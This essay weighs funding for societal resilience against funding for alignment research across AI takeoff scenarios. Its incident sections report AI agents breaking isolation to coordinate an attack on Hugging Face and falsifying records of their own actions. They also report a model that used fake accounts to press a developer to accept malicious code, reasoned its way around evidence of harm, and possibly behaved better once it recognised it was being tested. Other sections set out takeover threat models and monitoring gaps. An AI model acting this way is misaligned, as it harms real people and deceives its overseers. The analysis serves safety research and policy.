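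In *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user named Otto is sceptical of the safeguards the RAND paper recommends, because people have already beaten many of them. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, reached machines that weren't connected to the internet. Governments would also need years to test and retest their defences, which a fast takeoff wouldn't allow, and cryptography wouldn't protect against a weapon based on new science. An AI might not need to defeat everyone, since it could kill 1% of the world's population and frighten the rest into submission. Preventing that would mean securing thousands of nuclear warheads as well as water supplies, power plants and self-driving cars.

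These objections are mostly about whether people will apply the limits widely and correctly. Stuxnet worked because the machines were less isolated than their operators thought, not because it broke a law of physics. Otto also sees a large benefit if hardening works, because it would protect against anyone's AI, including one that a criminal had deliberately made dangerous. Alignment research can't do that, because someone with a copy of an open model can train its good behaviour away.

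### Secure software and broken codes

By late 2026 there was some evidence on both sides. The best news for defenders came from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. Verification used to be extremely slow. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had escaped notice for years.

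Those proofs covered test programs built for RISC-V chips, which have a relatively simple design. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof for the more complicated x86 chips used in most servers. Zellic and V12, both security groups, believe it is the first published machine-checked proof of how an entire Linux program behaves on x86. The proof covers the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the software that translated the program into that form.

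Buterin predicted this direction, and it happened without superintelligence. But the proofs fall far short of showing that the software is secure. A typical one shows that a test program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Other flaws cause no crash. For example, a hospital system might show one patient another's records while otherwise running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

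Engineers can prove that a program has no such bug only if they first write down exactly what it should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing these specifications becomes the bottleneck. Buterin accepted that some flaws would remain where human intentions are complicated, but thought critical systems would avoid this problem. That seems too optimistic, because even a rule as simple as "only authorised staff may open this valve" doesn't specify who counts as authorised, or what should happen when an authorised person is following an AI's advice.

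In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing its unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed for as long as the methods have. The companies didn't name the affected methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. But according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, though it also joined two other agencies in a statement that found no immediate and widespread threat.

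If an AI could forge the coded authorisation for Gruetzemacher's robots, the safeguard would stop nothing, and people might have relied on it instead of something better. Most everyday cryptography relies on problems that mathematicians believe are hard but have never proved are hard. The secrecy of a one-time pad is proven, and similar methods can show that a command is genuine, with only a tiny chance that a forger guesses correctly. These methods are inconvenient because someone has to deliver the secret numbers by hand, but a few hundred power stations could probably manage it. The December findings are therefore a strong reason not to treat every mathematical barrier as permanent, but a much weaker reason to doubt barriers that rely on proofs or physical separation.

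The findings also show that defenders can respond when they have time. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. The companies have moved their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is fast for a change of this kind, but too slow for a takeoff lasting three months. Defenders also benefited because the AI reported the weaknesses to people who wanted to fix them, whereas a misaligned AI might have kept them for itself.

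### Can defences deter an AI?

Defences might prevent an attack even if they couldn't defeat it. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly discourage an AI that already has a powerful position in the world. Suppose the AI values complete victory at 1, a failed attack at 0, and carrying on as it is at some number *v* in between. It gains by attacking only if

probability of victory > *v*

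An AI that governments trust and that already gets most of what it wants might have a *v* of 0.9. Defences that cut its chance of victory from 95% to 80% would then deter it, even though it would probably still win if it attacked. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month might have a *v* of 0.05, and would attack with or without those defences.

Deterrence also requires the AI to know about the defences and to expect people to use them. Gruetzemacher notes that a threat to shut down power or networks isn't credible if the shutdown would be catastrophic for the people who order it, so preparing society for a shutdown strengthens the deterrent. Kokotajlo's example of France is also relevant, because the risk of partial failure deters an AI much less if it would only lead to a longer war that the AI still wins.

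An AI that holds back may still want power and may wait until its chances improve. The value of deterrence then depends on what people can do with the extra time. That time might help a great deal if they are close to detecting the misalignment, but not at all if they are growing more dependent on the AI every month.

### How resilience changes the odds of each band

A simple way to value resilience is to give each scenario band a fixed probability, estimate how much a programme reduces the risk within each band, and add up the results. Here is an invented example for one large programme:

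| Band | Probability of band | Risk of existential catastrophe without programme | Risk with programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited rogue AI | 60% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Slow takeoff | 30% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Fast takeoff with decisive advantage | 10% | 80% | 80% |

The programme reduces total risk by 0.06 percentage points through the limited band and 0.15 through the slow one, or 0.21 in all. It appears to achieve nothing in the fast band. But if Buterin and Gruetzemacher are right, its main effect may be that fewer cases end up there. When defences leave an AI too weak to win at the moment it first attacks, the case counts as limited rogue AI, however fast the takeoff was. A complete calculation therefore has two parts:

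change in total risk = sum of (band probability × change in risk within band) + sum of (change in band probability × risk within band)

The formula is exact for small changes and close enough here. A model with fixed probabilities leaves out its second part, the effect of moving probability between bands. Suppose the programme also moves half a percentage point of probability from the fast band to the limited one. If the risk in those cases fell from 80% to the limited band's 0.9%, total risk would fall by another 0.4 percentage points, nearly tripling the programme's value.

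That would be too generous, because an AI that has narrowly missed a decisive advantage is far more dangerous than the average limited rogue AI. If the risk in the cases that move is 40%, the shift is worth 0.2 points. Although it affects only one future in 200, the shift still nearly doubles the value of the programme.

Defences that deter a weak AI may also backfire by leading it to wait and attack when it is strong. This moves the case out of the limited band and deprives people of the warning an early attack would have given. It is most likely with defences that make an early attack harder but would do nothing against a later one, such as patches for bugs that today's systems can find. Physical switches and air filters are less likely to have this effect because they remain useful against a stronger attacker.

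Alignment research can also change the band probabilities. An aligned AI close behind the leader could keep the leader from dominating, so a fair comparison has to count such shifts for both alignment and resilience. Nobody has measured how large they would be for any real programme. Buterin describes the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else as a "knob" that people can turn, though he calls his own arguments speculative. A funder who thinks a superintelligence would always find another route to dominance should put the shift close to zero, which makes the fixed-probability model about right. The shift should be larger for a funder who thinks the AI would still depend on power stations and data centres that people can switch off, and the model could then miss half the value of resilience.

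## What does resilience buy against weaker or slower-growing rogue AI?

Resilience has a better chance of working against an AI that can't yet take over. Such an AI may still do enormous harm, but people can fight back, repair the damage and change their plans. *Building global resilience to AI risks*, a post by the philanthropic advisory group Founders Pledge, describes resilience as work that raises the "takeover threshold", the level of capability at which an AI could disempower humanity. On this view, resilience helps from the time someone deploys a dangerous AI until that AI becomes an existential threat. That period might last a few weeks in a fast takeoff and several years in a slow one.

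Founders Pledge gives four reasons for funding resilience. It is a backup if prevention fails, much of it would also help in a pandemic or a nuclear war, and few philanthropists fund it. It may also be easier than prevention, because competition pushes companies and countries to deploy AI before it is safe. This last reason is less convincing than the others, since the same competition discourages governments from keeping AI out of power stations or paying for backup systems. The group itself made a small grant of $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to dangerous AI.

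### An attack by an AI in a hurry

Some writers on AI defence describe an early "blitz" attack by a limited rogue AI. The AI is much better than people at hacking but only about as good at long-term planning. It expects its developers to replace it within months, so it tries a plan that is unlikely to work. It attacks electricity, banking and phone networks at once, tries to get someone to produce a known pathogen, and blackmails people for money and help. It hopes the chaos will keep everyone too busy to shut it down.

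Resilience can block parts of this attack. In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Changing those details in time would have made them useless. People can also catch what software misses. In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute considered human review and good security practice critical to limiting the damage, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*.

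A weaker or slower-growing AI is easier to block than a superintelligence because, if it is in a hurry, it may need several attacks to succeed at once. Suppose its plan works only if the electricity, banking and phone networks all fail, and it has an 80% chance of bringing down each one. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or about 51%. Defences that cut each chance to 40% reduce this to about 6%. A stronger AI that needs only one of many routes to work has the advantage, because defenders must block them all.

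Even if the AI gets a pathogen released, resilience can limit the damage. In *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, Ben_Norman (2026) advises households to buy reusable respirators, at roughly £20 to £40 each, before a pandemic causes shortages, and suggests keeping one or two weeks of food, water and medicine. He expects this to matter in "messy middle" scenarios, where things go badly wrong but people can survive, and not in the most catastrophic ones. Across a country, respirators would let power-station staff and nurses keep working, and household supplies would give engineers a week or two to restart the grid before people went hungry.

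### Making a shutdown survivable

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts the emergency measures a government could use against a rogue AI by severity. The mildest disrupt no more than one data centre. More serious ones shut down whole regions of cloud computing or large parts of a network. The most drastic cut power and halt industrial production, which would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

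A leader might reasonably refuse to order that on the strength of an uncertain warning. Preparing society for a shutdown, which Gruetzemacher calls "resilience to containment measures", makes leaders more likely to act. A simple rule shows how. Ordering a shutdown saves lives on average if

*p* × *D* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real and the shutdown would stop it, *D* is the number of people the AI would otherwise kill, and *C* is the number the shutdown would kill. Suppose an attack would kill 2 million people and a two-week national blackout would kill 200,000. The leader should then wait until *p* reaches 10%. If hospitals have fuel for their generators, pharmacies hold larger stocks and people can keep warm, the blackout might kill 20,000, and a probability of 1% would be enough. Evidence is usually poor at the start of an emergency, so the lower threshold could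 allow a shutdown days earlier.

Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicines and power. He warns that network outages lasting only days could cause severe shortages, and that losing natural gas would be especially dangerous in cold countries in winter. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he finds that no state has acted on their work. He also doubts that existing government plans would cope with a nationwide emergency.

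If leaders ordered a blackout every time *p* reached 1%, about 99 in 100 blackouts would fail to stop a real attack, and each would kill 20,000 people. The rule's benefits would still match its harms on average, but the public would probably forbid further shutdowns after the first one or two. Better detection is therefore quite valuable alongside better preparation. Automatic circuit breakers, which cut connections when activity passes a set limit, are a partial exception. Nobody has to order them, so preparation makes them less harmful but no more likely to operate.

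### Recovering and learning

In a scenario called CyberChain Reaction, an AI locks human administrators out of critical systems. Hospitals, ports and other infrastructure slow drastically. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery takes weeks. A hospital with an offline copy of its records, and staff who know how to work on paper, could treat patients during those weeks and reopen fully much sooner.

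A recovery should be judged by more than its speed. Gruetzemacher argues that people must keep the ability to change course afterwards, so a recovery that restored electricity but left a single group in charge of the country would be inadequate. They must also learn from what happened. If engineers reconnect the same systems with the same weaknesses, the next AI can use the same methods more skilfully. Learning requires intact records, independent investigators and a government still able to act on their advice.

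These mechanisms work one after another, which affects how much each is worth. Suppose a blitz attack has a 50% chance of getting through, then a 40% chance of causing a social collapse, and the collapse has a 5% chance of being permanent:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 1%

Halving any one of these numbers cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Halving another cuts it to 0.25%, so the second programme removes half as much risk as the first. Small budgets can therefore achieve more against AI in this band than against a superintelligence with many routes to power. But no programme can remove more than the original 1%. The numbers are invented, and a long blackout could raise all three at once.

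### How severe are the scenarios?

Against weaker or slower-growing rogue AI, resilience mostly prevents harm short of existential catastrophe. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage. The team rated these 12 from 0 to 100 for severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing).

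| Category | What it covers | Number of the 12 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Damage below about $1.4 billion (a score of 62) that is easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximum, permanent harm | 4, all of them human extinction |

The bounded scenarios, one of which is CyberChain Reaction, include two critical infrastructure failures, two engineered pandemics, a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. The least costly does about $30 billion of damage.

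The scale is logarithmic, so disasters of very different sizes can have similar scores. A score of 100 stands for about $550 trillion and a score of 80 for about $620 billion, almost 900 times less. Resilience that lowered a disaster's score from 100 to 80 would prevent nearly all of the loss.

A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. Each scenario's two scores are therefore identical, and the chart can't distinguish a terrible pandemic that ends in a year from a less severe infiltration that lasts for decades. Someone planning resilience needs that distinction, because stockpiles help people outlast the pandemic but run out long before the infiltration ends. The counts also aren't probabilities. The team acknowledges that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may explain why it makes up a third of the list.

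A limited disaster can still raise existential risk if it escalates or leaves institutions too weak to deal with the next AI. A funder who counts only existential risk should give resilience credit for reducing these indirect risks, and one who also counts lives and money saved will value resilience against weaker or slower-growing rogue AI much more highly.

Jackson (2026) puts ordinary economic losses at the center of his argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper. He expects "normal AI accidents", drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, whatever safety devices people add. Most of these AI accidents would fall far short of a national catastrophe, but together they could consume much of what AI earns. A country that came second in the race to build advanced AI might then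 overtake the winner by losing less to accidents.

Jackson concludes that resilience becomes more important as AI risk grows more severe and spreads more easily between systems. That seems right up to a point. Resilience is worth little when accidents are trivial and a lot when they can cripple a country, but its value falls again once an AI is strong enough to overcome the defences.

If he is right that resilience makes companies and countries richer, they have their own reasons to pay for it, and a donor's next dollar may only replace money that a bank or an electricity company would have spent anyway. Donors will probably achieve more by funding measures that no single company profits from, such as planning for a national shutdown.

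### What happened in 2026

The largest known case of AI agents attacking a real target began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

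The agents were trying to trick the software that graded them, not to take power. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how that software worked, rather than at stealing answers. The attack is still relevant to resilience because the barriers between the agents failed, and the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. An assessment of the harm one agent could do would therefore have underestimated the group.

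The incident is much weaker evidence that defences can end such an attack. Activity fell sharply after many agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and METR did not know why so many stopped at once. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week. They didn't examine a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR noted where OpenAI had removed anything important.

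Learning from such an incident may become harder. The agents researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. One investigator wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, had better news for resilience. In November, its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described a sharp rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and established good practice could prevent nearly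 everything it had seen.

This is good evidence that blocking works against current attackers, but only if organisations do it. The attacks were succeeding because many had neglected the basics. The finding is also limited to attacks that the agency knew about. Those attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, and the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier. Because people directed the attacks, we can learn little from them about what a rogue AI would choose to do.

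The evidence a week later was less reassuring. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network for testing hackers, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Good practice is a strong defence against attackers who look for known mistakes, but it is weaker against those who can find mistakes nobody knew about.

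### Does harm from weak systems predict harm from strong ones?

Suppose a funder thinks resilience is equally likely to work or fail against a very strong AI. The funder should expect the November finding either way, because weak attackers who use familiar methods will fail against good defences whatever a superintelligence could do. If the finding had a 90% chance of appearing if resilience would work against a very strong AI, and an 80% chance if it would not, the funder's confidence that it would work should rise from 50% to only about 53%.

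For a similar reason, successful attacks are poor evidence that a more capable agent could defeat an army or would want to. An agent can steal data from a company just because the company is badly protected.

The observed cases are also unrepresentative, because clumsy systems get caught while a capable system with a dangerous aim has good reason to behave well until it can win. Many small incidents in a year might mean that AI is dangerous, that detection has improved, or that the systems are still too weak to hide. A quiet year might be reassuring, or it might mean that dangerous systems have become capable enough to hide, which would be more worrying than many small incidents.

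The 2026 incidents are much better evidence about the limited band itself. They show that AI agents can already carry out large unauthorised attacks, that groups of agents can do more than single agents, and that many organisations still have not taken cheap precautions.

### How a slow takeoff can still end in defeat

A takeoff lasting years gives people time to see attacks, repair weaknesses and build defences with the help of other AI systems. But it also gives AI time to become part of the systems people depend on. An electricity company might start by using AI to forecast demand, then two years later let it operate substations because competitors that do so can charge less. After another three years, the engineers who could run the grid by hand might have retired. If the AI then turned against people, it would already control the grid and wouldn't need to break in.

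Gruetzemacher calls a gradual loss of this kind "slow capture". It can happen without any AI planning it, as people lose skills and oversight weakens. An AI could also encourage it deliberately and wait to act until resistance was hopeless. In either case, dependence on AI could leave the balance of power as one-sided as after a fast takeoff, without any sudden jump in AI ability.

Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because it may be hard to tell when people lost it. They expect economic and strategic pressure to lead society eventually into a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability for a misaligned goal or a simple malfunction to trigger a loss of control. If they are right, resilience would still be useful even if alignment were completely solved. They left gradual disempowerment out of their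 12 scored scenarios, however, because its outcome was too uncertain to score.

Many forms of resilience do little against an AI that gradually becomes indispensable. Stored food doesn't restore lost skills, and faster software updates may increase dependence if an AI supplies them. The police, and any AI working for them, would have no legal reason to intervene if the AI broke no law before its final move. The more useful measures keep AI from becoming indispensable in the first place. Founders Pledge suggests banning advanced AI from areas such as the control of nuclear weapons. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the access and permissions that its task requires. A company can set these limits cheaply when it first installs a system, but ten years later it may have to rebuild its whole business to do so.

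Dependence on AI also undermines preparations for a shutdown. In the earlier example, preparation cut the deaths from a blackout from 200,000 to 20,000. If growing dependence then doubled the death toll every two years, it would reach 160,000 after six years. A government that wanted to keep the option of a shutdown would have to keep holding regular drills in which hospitals and food distributors worked without AI.

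### How much can people build in time?

The value of resilience in these bands depends on how long the dangerous but beatable period lasts. A measure protects people only after someone has noticed the danger, found the money and finished the work. Suppose it takes six months from the start of the period before anyone pays. The table uses invented but plausible building times:

| Measure | Time to build | Protection in a two-year period | Protection in a six-year period |
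|---|---|---|---|
| Security updates and new passwords | 3 months | 15 months | 5 years 3 months |
| Stocks of masks and medicines | 1 year | 6 months | 4 years 6 months |
| Spare transformers and manual grid controls | 4 years | None | 1 year 6 months |

If the period is short, a late start leaves time mostly for software and supplies. Larger projects need an early start, and Britain may not have much time left for one. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years and blames years of underinvestment in technology. Even the software work is large. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) tells organisations to prepare for updates that will address "decades of technical debt", meaning old shortcuts and outdated systems that nobody has repaired.

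AI could shorten some of these times, especially for finding and fixing software flaws. It would help less with transformers, which still need factories and skilled installers. A government that hands its defences over to AI to finish them sooner may also become dependent on AI, which it was trying to avoid. It could reduce that risk by using AI to design simple equipment, such as a manual switch, that people can inspect and operate without AI. A defence that needs an AI to run it every day is much riskier, even if it takes half as long to build.

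## Does alignment research keep its value when takeoff is fast?

A fast takeoff makes most resilience much less useful, but it also changes what alignment research can achieve, so the ranking of the two depends on both effects. If a fast takeoff cut the value of resilience by 90% and the value of alignment research by 95%, resilience would become more valuable relative to alignment research.

For either kind of spending, the value of the next dollar within a band is:

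existential risk in the band × share of that risk the dollar removes

Alignment research and resilience address the same risk. That risk is largest in a fast takeoff with decisive advantage, so removing even a small share of it there matters a lot. The two differ in how much of the risk they remove. Resilience has to hold against an AI that is trying to win, so it removes a smaller share as the AI gets stronger. Alignment research can still work at levels of capability where most defences fail, because nobody has to defeat an AI that does what its developers intend. How much the next dollar for alignment research adds depends on who else is funding it and on whether researchers have time to find out what works.

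### Would industry do the work anyway?

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in 2022 that takeoff speed determines who does most alignment research. In a fast takeoff, the danger of an AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it was in 2022, so people who already worry about existential risk have to do most of the work. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear early in products that can't threaten humanity, and companies have their own reasons to fix them. A donor should then look for the parts of the problem that companies will neglect.

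One of his examples was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He had once thought that industry would not come up with such methods on its own. By 2022 he expected companies to try the simple versions anyway, because they are fairly obvious, but he wasn't sure anyone would push them to their limits.

A simple model shows what this does to the value of outside money. Suppose each doubling of total spending on alignment removes the same amount of risk. The value of the next dollar is then

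*k* ÷ total spending

where *k* is larger the more each doubling achieves. If the world spends $1 billion on alignment in a fast takeoff and $20 billion in a slow one, the next dollar does a twentieth as much good in the slow one. But *k* may also be larger in a slow takeoff, because researchers can learn from more failures. If each doubling removes five times as much risk, the next dollar is worth a quarter as much as in the fast takeoff. At twenty times, it is worth the same.

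The model also assumes that industry spends its money on the right problems. One critic replied to Shlegeris that companies fix the faults customers notice and may unintentionally train their systems to hide the rest. Shlegeris thought users would notice slight misalignment, as many had with Facebook's news feed, and that small AI catastrophes would make the danger more obvious. The critic answered that Facebook changes its feed when people complain, so the faults that last are the ones nobody sees. If the critic is right, industry spending makes donations less useful for work on visible faults but not for work on hidden aims, which matter most for a takeover.

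Industry's fixes might also be too narrow. Another critic imagined engineers making a self-driving car behave well with a thousand separate patches, none of which would help align a different system.

The fast-takeoff half of the argument is now partly out of date. Shlegeris was comparing a slow takeoff with a fast one in which few people saw a problem. AI companies now investigate their own models' failures and publish the results, so a fast takeoff that began in 2027 would follow several years of alignment work at these companies. Outside funding would probably still achieve more than in a slow takeoff, but by a smaller margin than it seemed in 2022.

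### Fewer chances to learn

In a slow takeoff, researchers can try a method on one system, watch it fail and improve it before the next system arrives. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post that reconstructs OpenAI's strategy without fully endorsing it, therefore treats time during takeoff as more valuable than time before it. During takeoff, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and might do most of their useful work then. One commenter guessed that time during takeoff is worth ten times as much for alignment as time before it.

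Suppose the guess is right and takeoff is five years away. Measured in months of work at today's value:

| | Before takeoff | During takeoff | Total | Share done before takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff lasts three years | 60 | 360 | 420 | 14% |
| Takeoff lasts one month | 60 | 10 | 70 | 86% |

The fast takeoff leaves a sixth as much useful research as the slow one, so alignment is more likely to fail. But early research makes up most of that smaller total, so a funder can be more pessimistic about alignment in a fast takeoff and still think that a dollar spent on it today matters more than it would in a slow one.

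This holds only if the early research still applies to the systems that matter. The post quotes Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, on how much the task changed within a few years. Researchers had expected advanced AI to come from agents that learned by playing games and knew little about human values. Instead came language models, which already contained much information about what people want. A similar change during a one-month takeoff could make years of work irrelevant. Even without such a change, a method that relies on people checking an AI's answers works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones.

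Laboratories also need time to use what researchers find. If a laboratory needs two months to confirm that a method works and four to retrain its model, it can't use a method discovered during a three-month takeoff until the takeoff is over. The delay is still shorter than for most physical defences, because a laboratory can adopt a training method by itself. Every laboratory that might build a superintelligence would have to adopt the method, but in a fast takeoff there may be only one or two such laboratories.

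### Leaving the work to AI

The shortage of time would matter less if AI did the research. OpenAI's plan, as described in the 2023 post, was to use each generation of AI to help align the next. The plan assumes that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, and that an AI can be useful for the research before it is dangerous. Continuous progress matters more to this plan than slow progress, because a sudden jump could produce a system that the previous one can't help align.

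AIs doing alignment research at fifty times human speed could do more than twelve years' worth of human thinking in a three-month takeoff. However, faster thinking doesn't speed up every step. Suppose a project takes people ten months of thinking and two months of large experiments and human review. AIs could do the thinking in about six days, but the project would still take more than two months. A laboratory could run hundreds of such projects at once, but it would have time for only one round before the takeoff ended, so few projects could build on the results of others.

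The plan also needs every step to work. If each generation of AI has a 99% chance of aligning its successor, ten generations in a row succeed about 90% of the time, but if the chance is 90%, that drops to about 35%. Checking may also get harder just when it matters most, because people would have to judge research produced by AI systems that understand the subject better than they do. Demski's objection to defences designed by AI applies here too, since a misaligned AI could hold back the method that would have exposed it.

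If AI ends up doing most alignment research, much of the work funded today may turn out to be redundant. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people can leave for later AI to solve. They start from a sceptic who would work only on alignment. The sceptic argues that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and nothing else would matter, while an aligned one could solve every other problem. This argument would put alignment research first in every band.

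They accept part of the argument. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, then paying people to search for drugs by hand helps only until it does. But they think people should prepare now in any of three cases:

- The problem arrives before AI can help with it.
- The chance to act closes early. Institutions can take years to set up, for example, and rivals may agree to share power only while neither knows who will win.
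- Early work changes when AI can help, what kind of help it gives, or who can use it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover and highly destructive technologies among the problems that may arrive too early to leave to superintelligence. Much resilience work meets their criteria, because a rogue AI with limited capabilities could release a pathogen before anyone has an aligned superintelligence to stop it.

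Alignment research passes these tests too, because the first superintelligence has to be aligned before there is an aligned superintelligence to help. But by the same tests, some alignment research is more valuable than the rest. Finding ways to catch an AI that does careless or dishonest research would make later AI help more trustworthy. Collecting good data could bring that help forward by a few months, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think could be enormously useful when progress is so fast. A routine experiment that an AI could repeat in an afternoon next year is much less valuable, unless people need the result before then.

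### The Mythos 5 incident

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a good example of misalignment that people saw and studied before superintelligence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had asked the AI agent to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it also created fake accounts to press a volunteer developer to accept its code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

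In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the developer as a simulated character. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) recreated the situation without internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was real and unconnected to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet when it returned to the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

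When the team asked Mythos 5 whether the developer was real, it often gave bad arguments that he was simulated. For example, it cited an instruction file for AI coding assistants in his project, though many human developers use such files. The clearly invalid arguments all favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, a pattern the team calls "motivated reasoning". The team suspects that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but doesn't have enough information about its training to confirm this.

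The case supports Shlegeris in one respect, because a government institute and the model's developer both paid to study the problem once it was visible. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity for an earlier set of incidents. Few donors could have funded that search, and none could have done it without the company's data. The case is a weaker guide to what ordinary companies would do, because both organisations already treat severe AI risk as part of their job.

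It is much less clear whether anyone has fixed the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 considered that its alignment might be being tested in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often. They may have behaved better because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether recognising the test or better training explains the change. The improvement was also smaller in Anthropic's own simulations, which, according to eWeek, found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down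 from roughly 80%.

OpenAI's newer models, by contrast, did worse in the institute's simulations. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. In its reasoning, Astra usually described the results it was getting as fabricated, so it might act differently in a real setting. Still, this is some evidence that seeing a problem early doesn't guarantee that the next model will be better.

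The incident also gives reason to doubt the hope that AI will do the alignment research. An AI that reasons its way to whatever conclusion lets it finish the task would be a poor judge of whether an alignment method works, and it would be hard to supervise. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring software would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Mythos 5 also behaved worse on long tasks than its answers to direct questions suggested. If training can fail to carry over from one situation to another within the same model, it may also fail to carry over to a much stronger one.

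The institute published its investigation on 23 October, about three months after the incident, and the cause was still a hypothesis. Three months is a reasonable time to spend understanding a failure if takeoff lasts years, but a three-month takeoff would have been ending when the report came out.

### How each band moves the two values

In a fast takeoff with decisive advantage, alignment research probably loses less of its value than resilience does, because alignment research doesn't have to beat the AI and one or two laboratories could put it into practice. But this is mostly true of methods that are ready before takeoff begins, and it would be false if nothing learned from today's systems applied to a superintelligence.

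The table shows whether each band raises or lowers the value of the next dollar spent on an option, compared with that option's average across all three bands. It counts only existential risk.

| Band | Resilience | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Limited rogue AI | **Disputed.** Defences work best here, but there is little existential risk to remove unless a limited disaster escalates | **Down.** There is little existential risk to remove, and companies have their own reasons to fix visible faults |
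| Slow takeoff | **Up.** People have time to build defences, though the gain shrinks if they come to depend on AI | **Disputed.** Researchers can learn from failures, but industry money may leave less for donors to add |
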